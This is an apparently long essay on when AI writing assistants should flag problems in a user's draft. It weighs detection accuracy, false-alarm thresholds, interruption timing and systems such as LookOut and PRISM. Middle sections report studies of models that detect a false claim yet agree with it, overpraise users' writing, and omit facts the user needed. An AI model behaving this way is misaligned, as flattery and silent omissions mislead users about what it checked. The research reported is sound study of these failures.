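In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), researchers at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, sorted 234 corrections that Nikkei had printed. Wrong words, often names, accounted for 121 of them and wrong numbers or dates for 79. The researchers then planted similar errors in real articles and asked three models to mark the wrong words without consulting outside sources. GPT-5.4, the best of the three, was right 79% of the time when it marked a word as wrong, but it found only 39% of the wrong words. It did best when the surrounding text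 was enough to reveal the error, and much worse when it also needed knowledge about the world. It was also fairly good at catching wrong units and misplaced zeros, probably because they often make a figure absurd, such as a record body weight of 635 grams.

GPT-5.4's F1 score, which combines those two percentages, fell from 52% to 17% on 147 real errors that the newspaper had published. Professional editors had missed these errors, so they were presumably harder to catch than most slips in an email. The tests also covered only Japanese, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. These figures are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would catch the wrong total, but assistants will probably continue to catch errors that are visible in the text itself more often than other errors.

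Models also seem to lean towards accepting what they read. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that models that translated competently performed close to chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and that they missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. Many of the errors are common among native speakers, so the models had probably seen them many times in training.

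Something missing is harder to detect than something wrong. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time struggled to identify what someone had removed from a text. Its explanation is that a model can attend to words on the page but not to a gap. While looking for the gap, some Gemini models often wrote reasoning more than ten times as long as the document, and checking every email this way would take a lot of computation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which used chains of reasoning about images, found that both people and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented detail.

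A missing attachment is an exception, because the software can check whether the email has a file attached. If the draft contains "the schedule is attached" and no file is attached, a simple rule can catch the problem, and email programs have offered reminders like this for years. The rule won't catch a writer who attaches last year's schedule by mistake. It may also give a false alarm when someone writes "the file I attached on Monday".

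### What the assistant doesn't know

Whether the unkind remark about Martin is a problem depends on things that aren't in the email. If Martin made the same joke about himself on yesterday's call with Priya, she will read the line as friendly. Twitter had this problem when its early prompts about offensive replies interrupted people who were only teasing their friends.

Even with arithmetic, whether a mismatch is a mistake depends partly on context. The three items don't add up to £12,250, but the manager and Priya may have agreed on the phone to add a £2,000 management fee. In that case the total is right but the list is incomplete, and the manager may not need to be told about the mismatch.

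Irony, quotation and fiction cause a different difficulty, because the same words can serve opposite purposes. "Great work on the figures, Martin" could be sincere thanks or cruel sarcasm. Someone reporting harassment has to quote the abusive messages, and an assistant that softened them, or even fixed their spelling, would be altering evidence. Quotation marks are a clue, but people often paste text without them. A novel written as letters may look like real letters for several pages.

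*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) shows how missing context can make a sound comment look wrong. Judges assessed comments that people had written on students' essays and accepted 88% of them as accurate and helpful. The researchers then reread all 448 human comments that the judges had rejected. Some were useless, such as "same comment as earlier". Others correctly pointed out a contradiction, but the judges rejected them because the contradiction was visible only in the full essay, not in the selected excerpt. The judges also rejected personal remarks, including one that told a student it was "so cute" that they kept in touch with the library, which makes more sense coming from a teacher who knows the student.

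An assistant reading one email is often in the same position as those judges. It can be nearly certain what a sentence means and still have little idea whether it is a problem. Access to older messages and files would provide some of the missing context, but a phone call may leave no record, and only the manager knows whether the remark about Martin was a joke.

### Google Docs' wording suggestions of 2022

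Google faced this difficulty on a large scale. On 31 March 2022, it announced that Docs would suggest changes for word choice, active voice, conciseness and inclusive language, and would show "word warnings" about potentially inappropriate terms (Google, 2022). These appeared with a purple underline as people typed. Google turned them on by default for the business and education plans that included them, but users could switch them off.

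Within weeks, journalists were finding mistakes in the warnings. Vice's *Google’s AI-Powered ‘Inclusive Warnings’ Feature Is Very Broken* (2022) reports that when an editor at its technology site, Motherboard, typed the site's name, Docs warned her that some of her words "may not be inclusive to all readers". Another journalist got a warning about "landlord", with "property owner" and "proprietor" as alternatives. The staff then pasted in famous texts. Docs suggested changing John F. Kennedy's "for all mankind" to "for all humankind", and replacing "fierce" with "intense" in Martin Luther King's "the fierce urgency of now". It flagged nothing in a transcribed interview with the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, in which he uses a racial slur and talks about hunting Black people.

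It seems likely that the feature responded to individual words and phrases without taking account of who was speaking or why. "Landlord", "motherboard" and "mankind" all contain a gendered word, which may have triggered the suggestions. Making no suggestions on the Duke interview might have been right if the software had recognised a transcript, since a journalist shouldn't tidy up what an interviewee said, but it suggested changes to Kennedy's and King's words, which were also quotations. A Google spokesperson told Vice that the models learned from millions of common phrases and could pick up human biases from them.

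None of this shows how often the feature was wrong, because the journalists chose texts to look for failures. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Assistive Writing Feature Provided Allegedly Unnecessary and Clumsy Suggestions* collects five press reports but gives no error rates. The examples do show false alarms and a serious miss in the same feature, so making it more or less sensitive overall would have reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other.

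By 25 April, Google had paused the inclusive-language suggestions. The Washington Times (2022) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was examining concerns that the feature could "over or undercorrect certain phrases". On 20 May, Google added a note to its original announcement saying it had paused the rollout of the whole set while it worked on performance. People enrolled in the early test kept their access.

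In August 2023, Google (2023) brought back style suggestions with Proofread in Docs, which covers conciseness, active voice, wording and long sentences. Writers open a sidebar to see the suggestions and can filter them by type. Inclusive language isn't among these types or the improvements Google listed for the Gmail version in 2026. Google doesn't explain in either announcement what happened to the earlier warnings, but it seems to have kept the advice on style in its newer proofreading tools and left out the advice on inclusion.

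### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the drafts it flags if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 drafts contain a stranger's home address that the writer has forgotten about. A detector that catches 90% of them will find 45. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950 drafts, it will raise about 498 false alarms. Only 45 of its 543 or so flags, about 8%, will be right.

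| Clean drafts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | about 498 | about 8% |
| 1% | 45 | about 100 | about 31% |

The general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p \times s}{p \times s + (1-p) \times f}$$

where *p* is the share of drafts that have the problem, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of clean drafts that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. With *f* at 5%, catching all 50 addresses instead of 45 would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.45% of clean drafts.

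A detector's flags are right much more often when the problem is common. If 500 of the 10,000 drafts had the problem, about half of the flags from the detector with the 5% error rate would be right. A detector can therefore perform much better in a test than in use. If half the drafts in a test set contained the problem, about 95% of this detector's flags would be right.

False alarms also add up across checks. An assistant that looks for ten separate problems, and wrongly flags 1% of clean drafts for each, would raise a false alarm on almost one clean draft in ten if the mistakes were independent.

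Developers can reduce false alarms by making the model more cautious, but it will then miss more problems. *CLFEC* (2026), which covers corrections to professional Chinese writing, includes a prompt instructing the model to change only what is clearly incorrect. Such caution also does little about drafts like the one with the undisclosed management fee, where the model has good reason to be confident but is wrong.

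An 8% chance of being right could be more than enough to justify raising a concern about a possible suicide note, but it may be far too low to justify a comment on tone.

### Noticing a problem and not mentioning it

A model that would catch a wrong total in an email if asked "Is this right?" may still fail to flag it when asked to shorten the email. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) is about this kind of omission, where a model given a task leaves out safety-critical signals it could otherwise report. The name resembles inattentional blindness in people, best known from an experiment in which viewers counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit. The comparison may be a little misleading, because the viewers hadn't noticed the gorilla, whereas a model may have detected the error.

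Some evidence from inside models suggests that they can detect a false statement and still agree with it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each, many of the same attention heads (small components that pass information between parts of the text) were active both when the model judged a false statement on its own and when it responded to a user who believed one. Switching off these heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its rate of agreeing with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69% to 70%). The heads therefore seem to affect whether the model contradicts the user more than how well it judges facts. These tests used trivia and users who stated an opinion, so they don't establish that a model shortening an email has detected a wrong total in it.

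Letting a model think privately before it replies doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh et al., 2026) tested customer-service agents with and without a required private reasoning step. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel the garden hose in her order, but the shop could only cancel whole orders. The agent without the reasoning step told her this, and she decided not to cancel. The agent with the reasoning step never mentioned the rule, and she confirmed the cancellation.

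Li and colleagues present this as private reasoning that the agent didn't pass on to the customer. But the agent's private note, as printed, covers the refund method and the reason for cancelling, not the rule, so the agent may have overlooked it. Across five models and three service scenarios, requiring agents to reason helped in some settings and made results worse in others. A prompt that told agents to disclose what the customer needed to know reduced the damage.

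*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) is closer to the example email, because it tests what models do when a user asks for help and gets a fact wrong in the same message. Its researchers turned wrong answers from a multiple-choice benchmark into 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and tested seven models on them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers. If a model rejects a statement when asked whether it is true but lets it pass when asked for papers, the model didn't miss the error for lack of knowledge.

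When asked for help, the models pushed back 65.3% of the time. Most pushed back less than when asked directly, though two Qwen models showed little difference. The models also deferred more to a claim from a textbook than to the same claim from a friend.

Many of the replies that pushed back were hard to recognize as corrections. Of all the replies to requests for help, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement (60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), and only about 36% pushed back without also affirming the statement. Many of that 36% were indirect, with phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The replies averaged about 47 lines, two or three of which contained the pushback.

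To check whether people noticed, the researchers then asked 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese to rate the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even then, only 46.7% of the English speakers' final ratings were "inaccurate", compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. Chinese speakers corrected their ratings significantly only when the reply began with affirmation and followed it with indirect pushback.

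The manager knows much more about the prices in the email than these paid participants knew about the technical claims they read, so a hint might be enough for the manager. But if a reply praises the "clear breakdown of costs" and suggests, thirty lines later, that the figures "may benefit from a second look", the manager could easily miss the suggestion. A test that only checked whether the model had pushed back would count that reply as a success.

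The researchers also tried making the models begin their replies with "Wait a minute". This made the models push back more, and in English some pushed back as much as they did when asked directly. However, it also led to some objections to true statements.

### Flattery about the user's own writing

Praise can hide a problem even more effectively than vague wording. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models praised people more than their contribution deserved, given the ability expected of them. For example, "great work" may suit a child who solves an easy sum, but probably not an engineer who does the same. By this measure, praise was excessive in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

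Overpraise varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of chemistry answers but 41.9% of answers to moral questions. It also described the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having a "poetic, contemplative quality." The tests used short answers and statements, not email drafts. If the pattern carries over, an assistant would be more likely to flatter the manager about the email's tone than about its arithmetic, and the manager would find flattery about tone harder to check.

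Flattery also appears in feedback on longer work. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found that a model marking statistics exams would write "Good work" and then explain that the answer was incomplete. The model had clearly detected the gap, and the student could find it by reading on. When a model praises a nonsense sentence and adds no criticism, the writer can't tell from the reply whether it missed the problem or detected it and praised the sentence anyway.

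Many writers like praise, and it isn't always bad for them. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), people who tried an AI writing tutor called Writor gave their highest rating to its balance of praise and criticism. Its designers were worried about flattery, so they tied each compliment to something specific in the text and had Writor make slightly more suggestions than compliments.

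Unlike Writor's users, who came for feedback, the project manager only wanted a shorter email. If the assistant returns the email with the comment "This is clear and professional", the manager may reasonably assume that it has checked the figures. Returning only the shortened email gives less of that impression, so an assistant that won't mention the total should at least leave out the compliment.

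## Weighing the cost of speaking against the cost of silence

An assistant that has found the wrong total can't be sure the manager needs to hear about it, and any comment takes some of the manager's attention. To decide whether to speak, the assistant has to compare the harm of making an unnecessary comment with the harm of leaving out a necessary one, and one is often much worse than the other. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who led Lumiere, set out a way to compare them in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

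### LookOut, an assistant that could ask first

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an Outlook add-on that helped people put meetings in their calendars. When someone opened an email, LookOut used the wording to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether they wanted to. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit or save. When it couldn't find an exact day and time in the message, it showed the most relevant week instead, because Horvitz thought software should do less, but do it correctly, when it can't be certain.

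LookOut also had to wait before offering help, since people want to read a message before they accept help with it. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with message length roughly along a sigmoid curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. LookOut delayed its offers to match, and users could set a fixed delay or let it learn their own habits. If nobody answered its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

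LookOut never commented on anyone's writing, and its delays suited readers. They may not suit writers, because a total that looks wrong in a draft may just be unfinished. LookOut's rule for deciding whether to act at all applies to writing much more easily than its delays do.

### The speaking threshold

The rule is to act only when the expected value of acting is higher than the expected value of doing nothing. For a flag, the calculation needs three quantities:

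- *p* is the probability that the draft has a real problem, meaning one the writer needs to know about.
- *B* is the benefit of a justified flag, or how much better a flag is than silence when there is a real problem.
- *C* is the cost of a false alarm, or how much worse a flag is than silence when there isn't one.

A flag gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so speaking is worthwhile when

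$$pB > (1-p)C$$

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The right-hand side is the speaking threshold. If a justified flag helps exactly as much as a false alarm hurts, the assistant should speak when a problem is more likely than not. If the flag helps nine times as much, a probability just above 10% is enough. If it doesn't help at all, the threshold is 100% and the assistant should never speak, even when it is certain that the manager apologised for the delay.

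Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn that the formula assumes the probability and the benefit are independent, and that some medical uses count the same outcome in both. A designer could make a similar mistake with the remark about Martin. If "a real problem" means that Priya takes offence, *p* already accounts for the chance that she won't mind, so also lowering *B* for that reason counts it twice.

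*B* also depends on what would have happened without the flag. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, value an alert about a new email by how much the user gains from learning of it now instead of when they next check their inbox. A manager who usually rereads the figures before sending gains less from a flag than one who never does. If the manager would catch half of these errors anyway, *B* falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%.

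### Choosing between silence, a flag and a change

The same method works for more than two options. The values below are invented for illustration, and one unit is the harm done by one needless flag.

| Response | No problem | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | −9 |
| Flag | −1 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | −20 | +1 |

Silence does no harm when the draft is fine, but it does a lot when the email goes out with the wrong price. An unrequested change saves the manager a little work if it is right, but a wrong one adds an error to a correct email, and the manager may never notice.

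Weighting each pair of values by its probability gives these expected values:

- Silence: −9*p*
- Flag: −1(1 − *p*) = *p* − 1
- Unrequested change: −20(1 − *p*) + *p* = 21*p* − 20

Flagging a problem is better than staying silent when *p* − 1 > −9*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.10. Changing the text is better than flagging when 21*p* − 20 > *p* − 1, which simplifies to *p* > 0.95. Between those two probabilities, the assistant should flag the problem and leave the text alone.

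If the software could not flag concerns, changing the text would be better than silence above about 0.67. Being able to flag a concern with little burden on the writer therefore removes most of the case for changing text unasked. The second threshold also depends heavily on how much harm a wrong change does. For a typo with a visible Undo link, a wrong correction might do 2 units of harm instead of 20, and changing the text would then be better than flagging above 0.50.

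*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act without being asked, extends the method to any number of options. On a graph of expected value against *p*, each option is a straight line, and the best option at a given *p* is the one whose line is highest there. An offer to revise would be a fourth line, probably close to the line for flagging.

### The thresholds applied to the example email

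The weaker of the two detectors compared earlier was right in about 8% of its flags for forgotten home addresses. This is just below the 10% threshold, so with these values it should not be used to raise concerns. In 10,000 drafts, its 45 correct flags would gain 405 units and its roughly 498 false alarms would lose 498, for a net loss of about 93. The better detector, which was right in 31% of its flags, would gain the same 405 units and lose only about 100. Neither is nearly accurate enough to delete addresses by itself.

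The conclusion about the weaker detector could easily change. The detector would be worth using if catching one leaked home address were worth more than about eleven false alarms, which seems reasonable. Also, 8% is an average, so if the detector can distinguish its stronger cases from its weaker ones, it can flag only the drafts above 10%.

The total in the manager's email certainly disagrees with the other figures, and the chance that the manager needs to know might be 90%, allowing for an agreed fee that isn't listed. That easily justifies a flag. Changing the total without being asked depends instead on the chance that £10,250 is correct, which could be only 70% if the testing fee might be the mistake. The change would then have an expected value of −5.3, compared with −0.1 for the flag.

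The assistant should also flag the delivery date. The attached schedule may be out of date, or the manager may know about the difference, but even a 50% chance of a real problem is far above the threshold. The same reasoning applies to the address. Deleting the old thread would remove the site-access details that the manager kept for Priya.

The remark about Martin is the only fault that the assistant may do better not to mention. Flagging it adds little because the manager already knows what the sentence says, and an unwanted comment on tone is probably more annoying than one on arithmetic. With *B* at 3 and *C* at 2, the threshold is 0.40, so the assistant should say nothing if there is a 20% chance that the manager wants to hear about the remark. Slightly different guesses would reverse this conclusion, but not the one about the total.

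The possible suicide note is at the other extreme. If missing a real note is 500 times as bad as bothering a novelist, the assistant should speak up whenever the chance that the note is real is above about 0.2%.

### PRISM

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, turned this kind of rule into a working system for AI agents that offer help unasked. The system decides whether to offer someone help with what they are doing, for example when a programmer's automated tests fail, but they didn't design it to comment on writing.

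PRISM first estimates the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they would accept it. These can differ a lot. The manager might need to hear that the remark about Martin is a bad idea but dismiss the comment at once, or might happily accept a tidier greeting that the email didn't need.

The system then compares the chance of acceptance with a threshold:

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}} \times C_{\text{FN}}}$$

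The cost of a false alarm, *C*<sub>FA</sub>, arises when the assistant offers help and the person rejects it. The cost of a miss, *C*<sub>FN</sub>, arises when the assistant stays silent and the person needed help and would have accepted it. If *C*<sub>FA</sub> is 1 and *C*<sub>FN</sub> is 9, the assistant should offer help to someone who certainly needs it when the chance of acceptance is at least 10%. That threshold rises to about 18% when the chance of need is 50%, and to about 53% when it is 10%.

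If the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning before it decides. About 11% of cases went through this step. In the others, more reasoning was unlikely to change the decision.

For training, Fu and colleagues used a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, as a teacher and gave each of its decisions a score:

$$R = y_{\text{accept}} - (q_{\text{need}} - y_{\text{need}})^2 - (q_{\text{accept}} - y_{\text{accept}})^2$$

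The *q* terms are the teacher's estimated probabilities, and the *y* terms are 1 or 0 depending on what actually happened. The score is therefore higher when an offer is accepted and lower when the probabilities are far off. The last term applies only when the teacher predicted a need. The researchers kept the 1,800 best examples and used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The training objective was the sum of the model's errors in estimating need, its errors in estimating acceptance, and a "burden" penalty for false alarms and excessive slow reasoning. The acceptance part includes a statistical correction because people can accept or reject only the offers they receive.

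The researchers tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity, with a panel of three AI models judging whether help was wanted. PRISM offered help on 98.9% of the occasions when it was wanted, and 22.9% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 50.2% for an earlier system for the same task. Qwen3-8B without PRISM's training is probably a fairer comparison. Its offers were unwanted 26.7% of the time, but it offered help on only 73.8% of the occasions when it was wanted. PRISM therefore improved on its base model mainly by missing fewer of those occasions.

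PRISM's share of unwanted offers was lowest, at 21.2%, when it used slow reasoning only near the threshold. The share was 24.8% when it always used slow reasoning and 28.9% when it never did. The researchers could also adjust PRISM without retraining it by changing the relative costs of false alarms and misses. When they raised the cost of a false alarm from a quarter of the cost of a miss to 1.2 times that cost, unwanted offers fell from 29.6% to 23.2%, but the share of occasions when PRISM caught that help was wanted also fell, from 100% to 89.6%.

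The evidence for the formula is weaker. On the untrained model, a fixed threshold of 0.5 beat one that varied with need, apparently because the model's probabilities were unreliable. According to an appendix, the code also uses a threshold that rises with need, which contradicts the paper's reasoning. The results support estimating need and acceptance separately more than they support this way of combining them. PRISM did slightly worse on writing than on coding, with 26.6% of offers unwanted against 25.2%. Even on writing, its task was to offer help, and finding faults in a text may be harder.

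### Estimating the values

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues (2023) tried to measure when suggestions are worth showing in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. They counted a suggestion as worth showing if it saved more writing time than it took to check and edit. But with logs of about 169,000 suggestions to 535 programmers, their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They instead used the probability that a programmer would accept a suggestion, and calculated that Copilot could have hidden about 25% of its suggestions, roughly 95% of which programmers would have rejected.

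How disruptive an interruption is depends on what someone is doing. In a smaller set of data from 21 programmers, predictions of whether they would accept a suggestion were right 62% of the time without information about what they were doing and 84% of the time with it. An email program can't easily tell whether the manager is concentrating or just looking for the Send button.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of benefit. When Mozannar and colleagues used predicted acceptance to choose which part of a correct solution to show, the model often selected tiny fragments, because the first word of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole. A writing assistant that learned from acceptance might similarly favour comma corrections over questions about the price. As Tang and colleagues point out, a system gets no reaction when it stays silent, so acceptance data contain no record of the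 times it should have spoken.

*Edit Recommendation* shows why a higher success rate isn't always an improvement. Kikuta (2026) tested whether models could guess the next edit a person would request to AI-generated code, documents or emails. The best model's set of five guesses included the right one 47% of the time. Showing a set only when a second model was confident in it raised this to 62%, but hid 72% of the sets, including 63% of those with the right guess. That means about 41% of the hidden sets contained the right guess. Hiding them makes sense only if a useless set does more than about 70% as much harm as a useful one does good. A writer willing to see nine useless sets to get one useful one would be better off seeing the hidden sets too.

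The probabilities also need checking. They are calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the drafts that the model gives a 10% chance of having a problem actually have one. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), the correction for overconfidence was large enough to lower a raw estimate of 96% to about 73%. With the values above, an assistant using the raw estimate would change the text, while one using the corrected estimate would only flag it. LookOut's first training set may have caused a similar error, because half of its messages concerned calendars, probably a larger share than in most inboxes.

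With calibrated probabilities, the formula works well without further tuning. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a case in which one wrong automatic action counted as much as ten human reviews. The formula's threshold gave an average cost of 0.248 per item, compared with 0.234 for the threshold that best fitted the data. When a wrong action counted as much as 100 reviews, a fitted threshold could do worse than the formula on new data, because the fit depended on a handful of errors. Developers of checks for rare and serious problems would have the same difficulty fitting a threshold.

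A company that updates the model it uses to flag concerns should recalibrate the threshold for raising them, even if the new model is better overall. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) found that the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across six models.

### Costs that fall on other people

Horvitz counts value "for the user", which suits a calendar assistant. But in the example email, the other customer would suffer most from the leaked address. If we count only the manager's embarrassment and legal risk, *B* might be 2, which gives a threshold of 33%. Including the customer's loss could raise *B* to 9 or more and lower the threshold to 10% or less, though the manager has to deal with the false alarms in either case.

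The medical version of the formula lets a patient give extra weight to the harms they particularly dislike, which seems fair because the same patient gets both the benefit and the side effects. With an email, the manager would decide how much weight to give the customer's privacy, and might give it little. If the software company decided instead, it would be taking up the manager's attention for someone else's benefit. The formula doesn't determine how to weigh one person's safety against another's annoyance.

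A flag helps other people only if the writer acts on it. The manager would probably remove a forgotten address, so most of the customer's loss counts toward *B*. But the manager made the remark about Martin deliberately and may well keep it, so only a small part of Martin's loss counts. PRISM partly accounts for this by estimating how likely the writer is to accept a flag. But if a writer regularly dismissed privacy flags, a system like PRISM would learn to show fewer of them, and strangers in that writer's email threads would lose protection.

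### Limits that a benefit can't outweigh

If a loss of autonomy is simply weighed against the benefits of acting, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. At a 99% chance that £10,250 is correct, the illustrative values favour changing the total without asking. Tang and colleagues avoid this by making permission a requirement. Their model first removes every action that the user hasn't authorised or that has more than a set chance of causing severe harm, then compares the expected values of the rest. Only verified consent counts as permission, so the manager's acceptance of the last twenty corrections doesn't authorise the assistant to make the next one by itself.

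Under this limit, "shorten this" permits cuts but not a new price, however confident the model is. The assistant gives up a small expected gain, about 0.8 units at 99% confidence, but the manager can rely on the figures staying as typed. That reliability has value even if the benefit isn't visible in any single email. The limit also protects against overconfidence, which matters most at the very high probabilities where changing the text looks attractive. However, a strict version would ban Autocorrect for anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

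Privacy is harder to classify. The assistant could search the manager's mailbox to find out whether the customer had agreed to share the address. This would improve the estimate of *p* but require reading more private messages. Tang and colleagues treat privacy as a cost or a budget once an action has permission. That seems workable for searching the manager's own email, but a firm limit seems better for sending the draft to anyone else, because the writer can't undo that.

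The assistant should have some fixed rules that require it to speak. Fu and colleagues say that a system like theirs needs hard safety rules so that its cost calculation can't suppress critical security warnings. The same argument applies to the suicide note. If the assistant learned that people usually dismiss its question about a goodbye letter, it would lower its estimate of the chance of acceptance and might eventually stop asking. A fixed rule to ask once would prevent this.

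### How one flag affects the next

The formula treats each flag as a separate decision, but people pay less attention to each one when there are many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied more than 1.2 million reminders shown to 112 primary-care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance was also lower when reminders about the same patient were repeated. But new reminders didn't lose their effect over the following months, so the number shown together may matter more than how long people have been seeing them.

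When deciding whether to raise a flag, the assistant should therefore consider how much attention it will take from later ones. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes an algorithm for prompting people to exercise that does something similar, using a "dosage variable" to represent the accumulated burden of earlier prompts. A simpler method is to limit the number of flags and have the assistant use them on the problems where they would help most. Horvitz and colleagues suggest grouping several alerts into one interruption, although a longer alert takes more effort to read.

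Suppose the 30% figure applied to flags on an email. This is a big assumption, because the study compared clinicians with different workloads and didn't show that the extra reminders caused the drop. If the manager would certainly act on a single flag, two flags would lead to 1.4 corrections on average, three to about 1.47 and four to about 1.37. Flagging only the total, the date and the address would then lead to more corrections than flagging all four problems, because adding the comment about Martin would make the manager less likely to act on the other three.

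## The timing and form of a comment

An assistant that has decided to mention the wrong total must still choose when and how to do it. It could comment while the manager is typing, when the manager pauses, at the end of a sentence, when the manager selects text, or just before the email is sent. The comment could range from a faint mark in the margin to a box that holds up the email. A manager who is concentrating on the next sentence may ignore even a correct comment.

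### Interruptions and task boundaries

Most research on interruptions used messages that had nothing to do with the person's work. Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave people short tasks, such as adding numbers and reading passages, and interrupted them with news headlines or questions about the markets, during a task or between tasks. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey summarise the finding that people interrupted during a task took up to 27% longer, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as anxious.

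Interruptions also harm writing. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2014) had 54 students outline and write three essays, and interrupted them while they outlined, while they wrote or not at all. The essays were worse in both interrupted conditions, and the students wrote fewer words when interrupted during the writing.

Interruptions are less annoying at some moments than at others. For *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and note where each step ended. Then 16 students did similar tasks, including correcting a Word document and summarising a film clip, while full-screen news alerts interrupted them. The best moments were just after an edit, or between writing the summary and saving it. Alerts at moments like these caused 56% less annoyance than those at the worst moments, such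 as the middle of an edit. The students' ratings of their own performance didn't differ significantly.

Psychologists call the boundary between two steps in a task a breakpoint. Mental effort seems to drop briefly there, which would explain why interruptions are easier to bear. Iqbal and Bailey's Oasis system could delay a notification until the user reached a breakpoint, such as the end of a sentence or paragraph. Their earlier experiments had found that interruptions were even less disruptive at larger breakpoints, such as a switch to another program.

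Some experiments have not found harm from interruptions. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* covers three experiments, one using anagrams and another using time pressure, none of which showed that interruptions make junior doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

An unsolicited concern also differs from a news alert because it is about the text the writer is working on. A comment such as "These figures disagree" may be easiest to deal with while the manager still has the figures in mind. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) found that the content of a notice determines which kind of breakpoint suits it.

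Programming assistants are a closer comparison because they comment on what the user is working on. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant offered unrequested suggestions. The programmers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared after a commit, when a programmer records a finished piece of work. They opened only 31% of those that appeared after they had rejected an AI edit, and actively dismissed 62%. One said that these felt "like advertisement". A manager who has just rejected the assistant's shortened email would probably feel the same about an unrequested comment. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53% of 398 unrequested interventions, and with 73% of those that followed a change to several lines of code.

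Many systems try to detect when a person is struggling. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) used skin sensors and mouse movements to time explanations for 32 people answering factual questions, and accuracy rose from 41% to 62%. But someone who types £12,250 by mistake isn't struggling and may type it quickly and confidently, so signs of difficulty can't reveal such a slip. At most, they can help an assistant decide when to mention a slip it has already found.

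### What writers did with 1,100 comments

The best evidence about writing comes from the September 2026 diary study by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University and Google DeepMind. Sixteen people set up their own "partners" and used them for a week. They worked at a large software company and already used AI for writing at least weekly. They completed 66 sessions of about 390 words each, on subjects from fiction to technical notes.

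The system looked for an opportunity to comment after five seconds without typing, one second after the end of a sentence, or five seconds after the writer selected some text. Writers could change these delays. A language model then read the draft, the writer's goal and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes, and chose at most two partners whose conditions were met. Each appeared as a small tag in a panel on the right, level with the cursor. The tag showed only an emoji and a name, and clicking it opened the suggestion. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded and disappeared after 15 seconds.

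| Moment | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the partner to edit | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 64% | 23% | 12% | 660 |
| End of sentence | 56% | 15% | 29% | 295 |
| Text selected | 35% | 10% | 54% | 145 |
| All | 58% | 20% | 22% | 1,100 |

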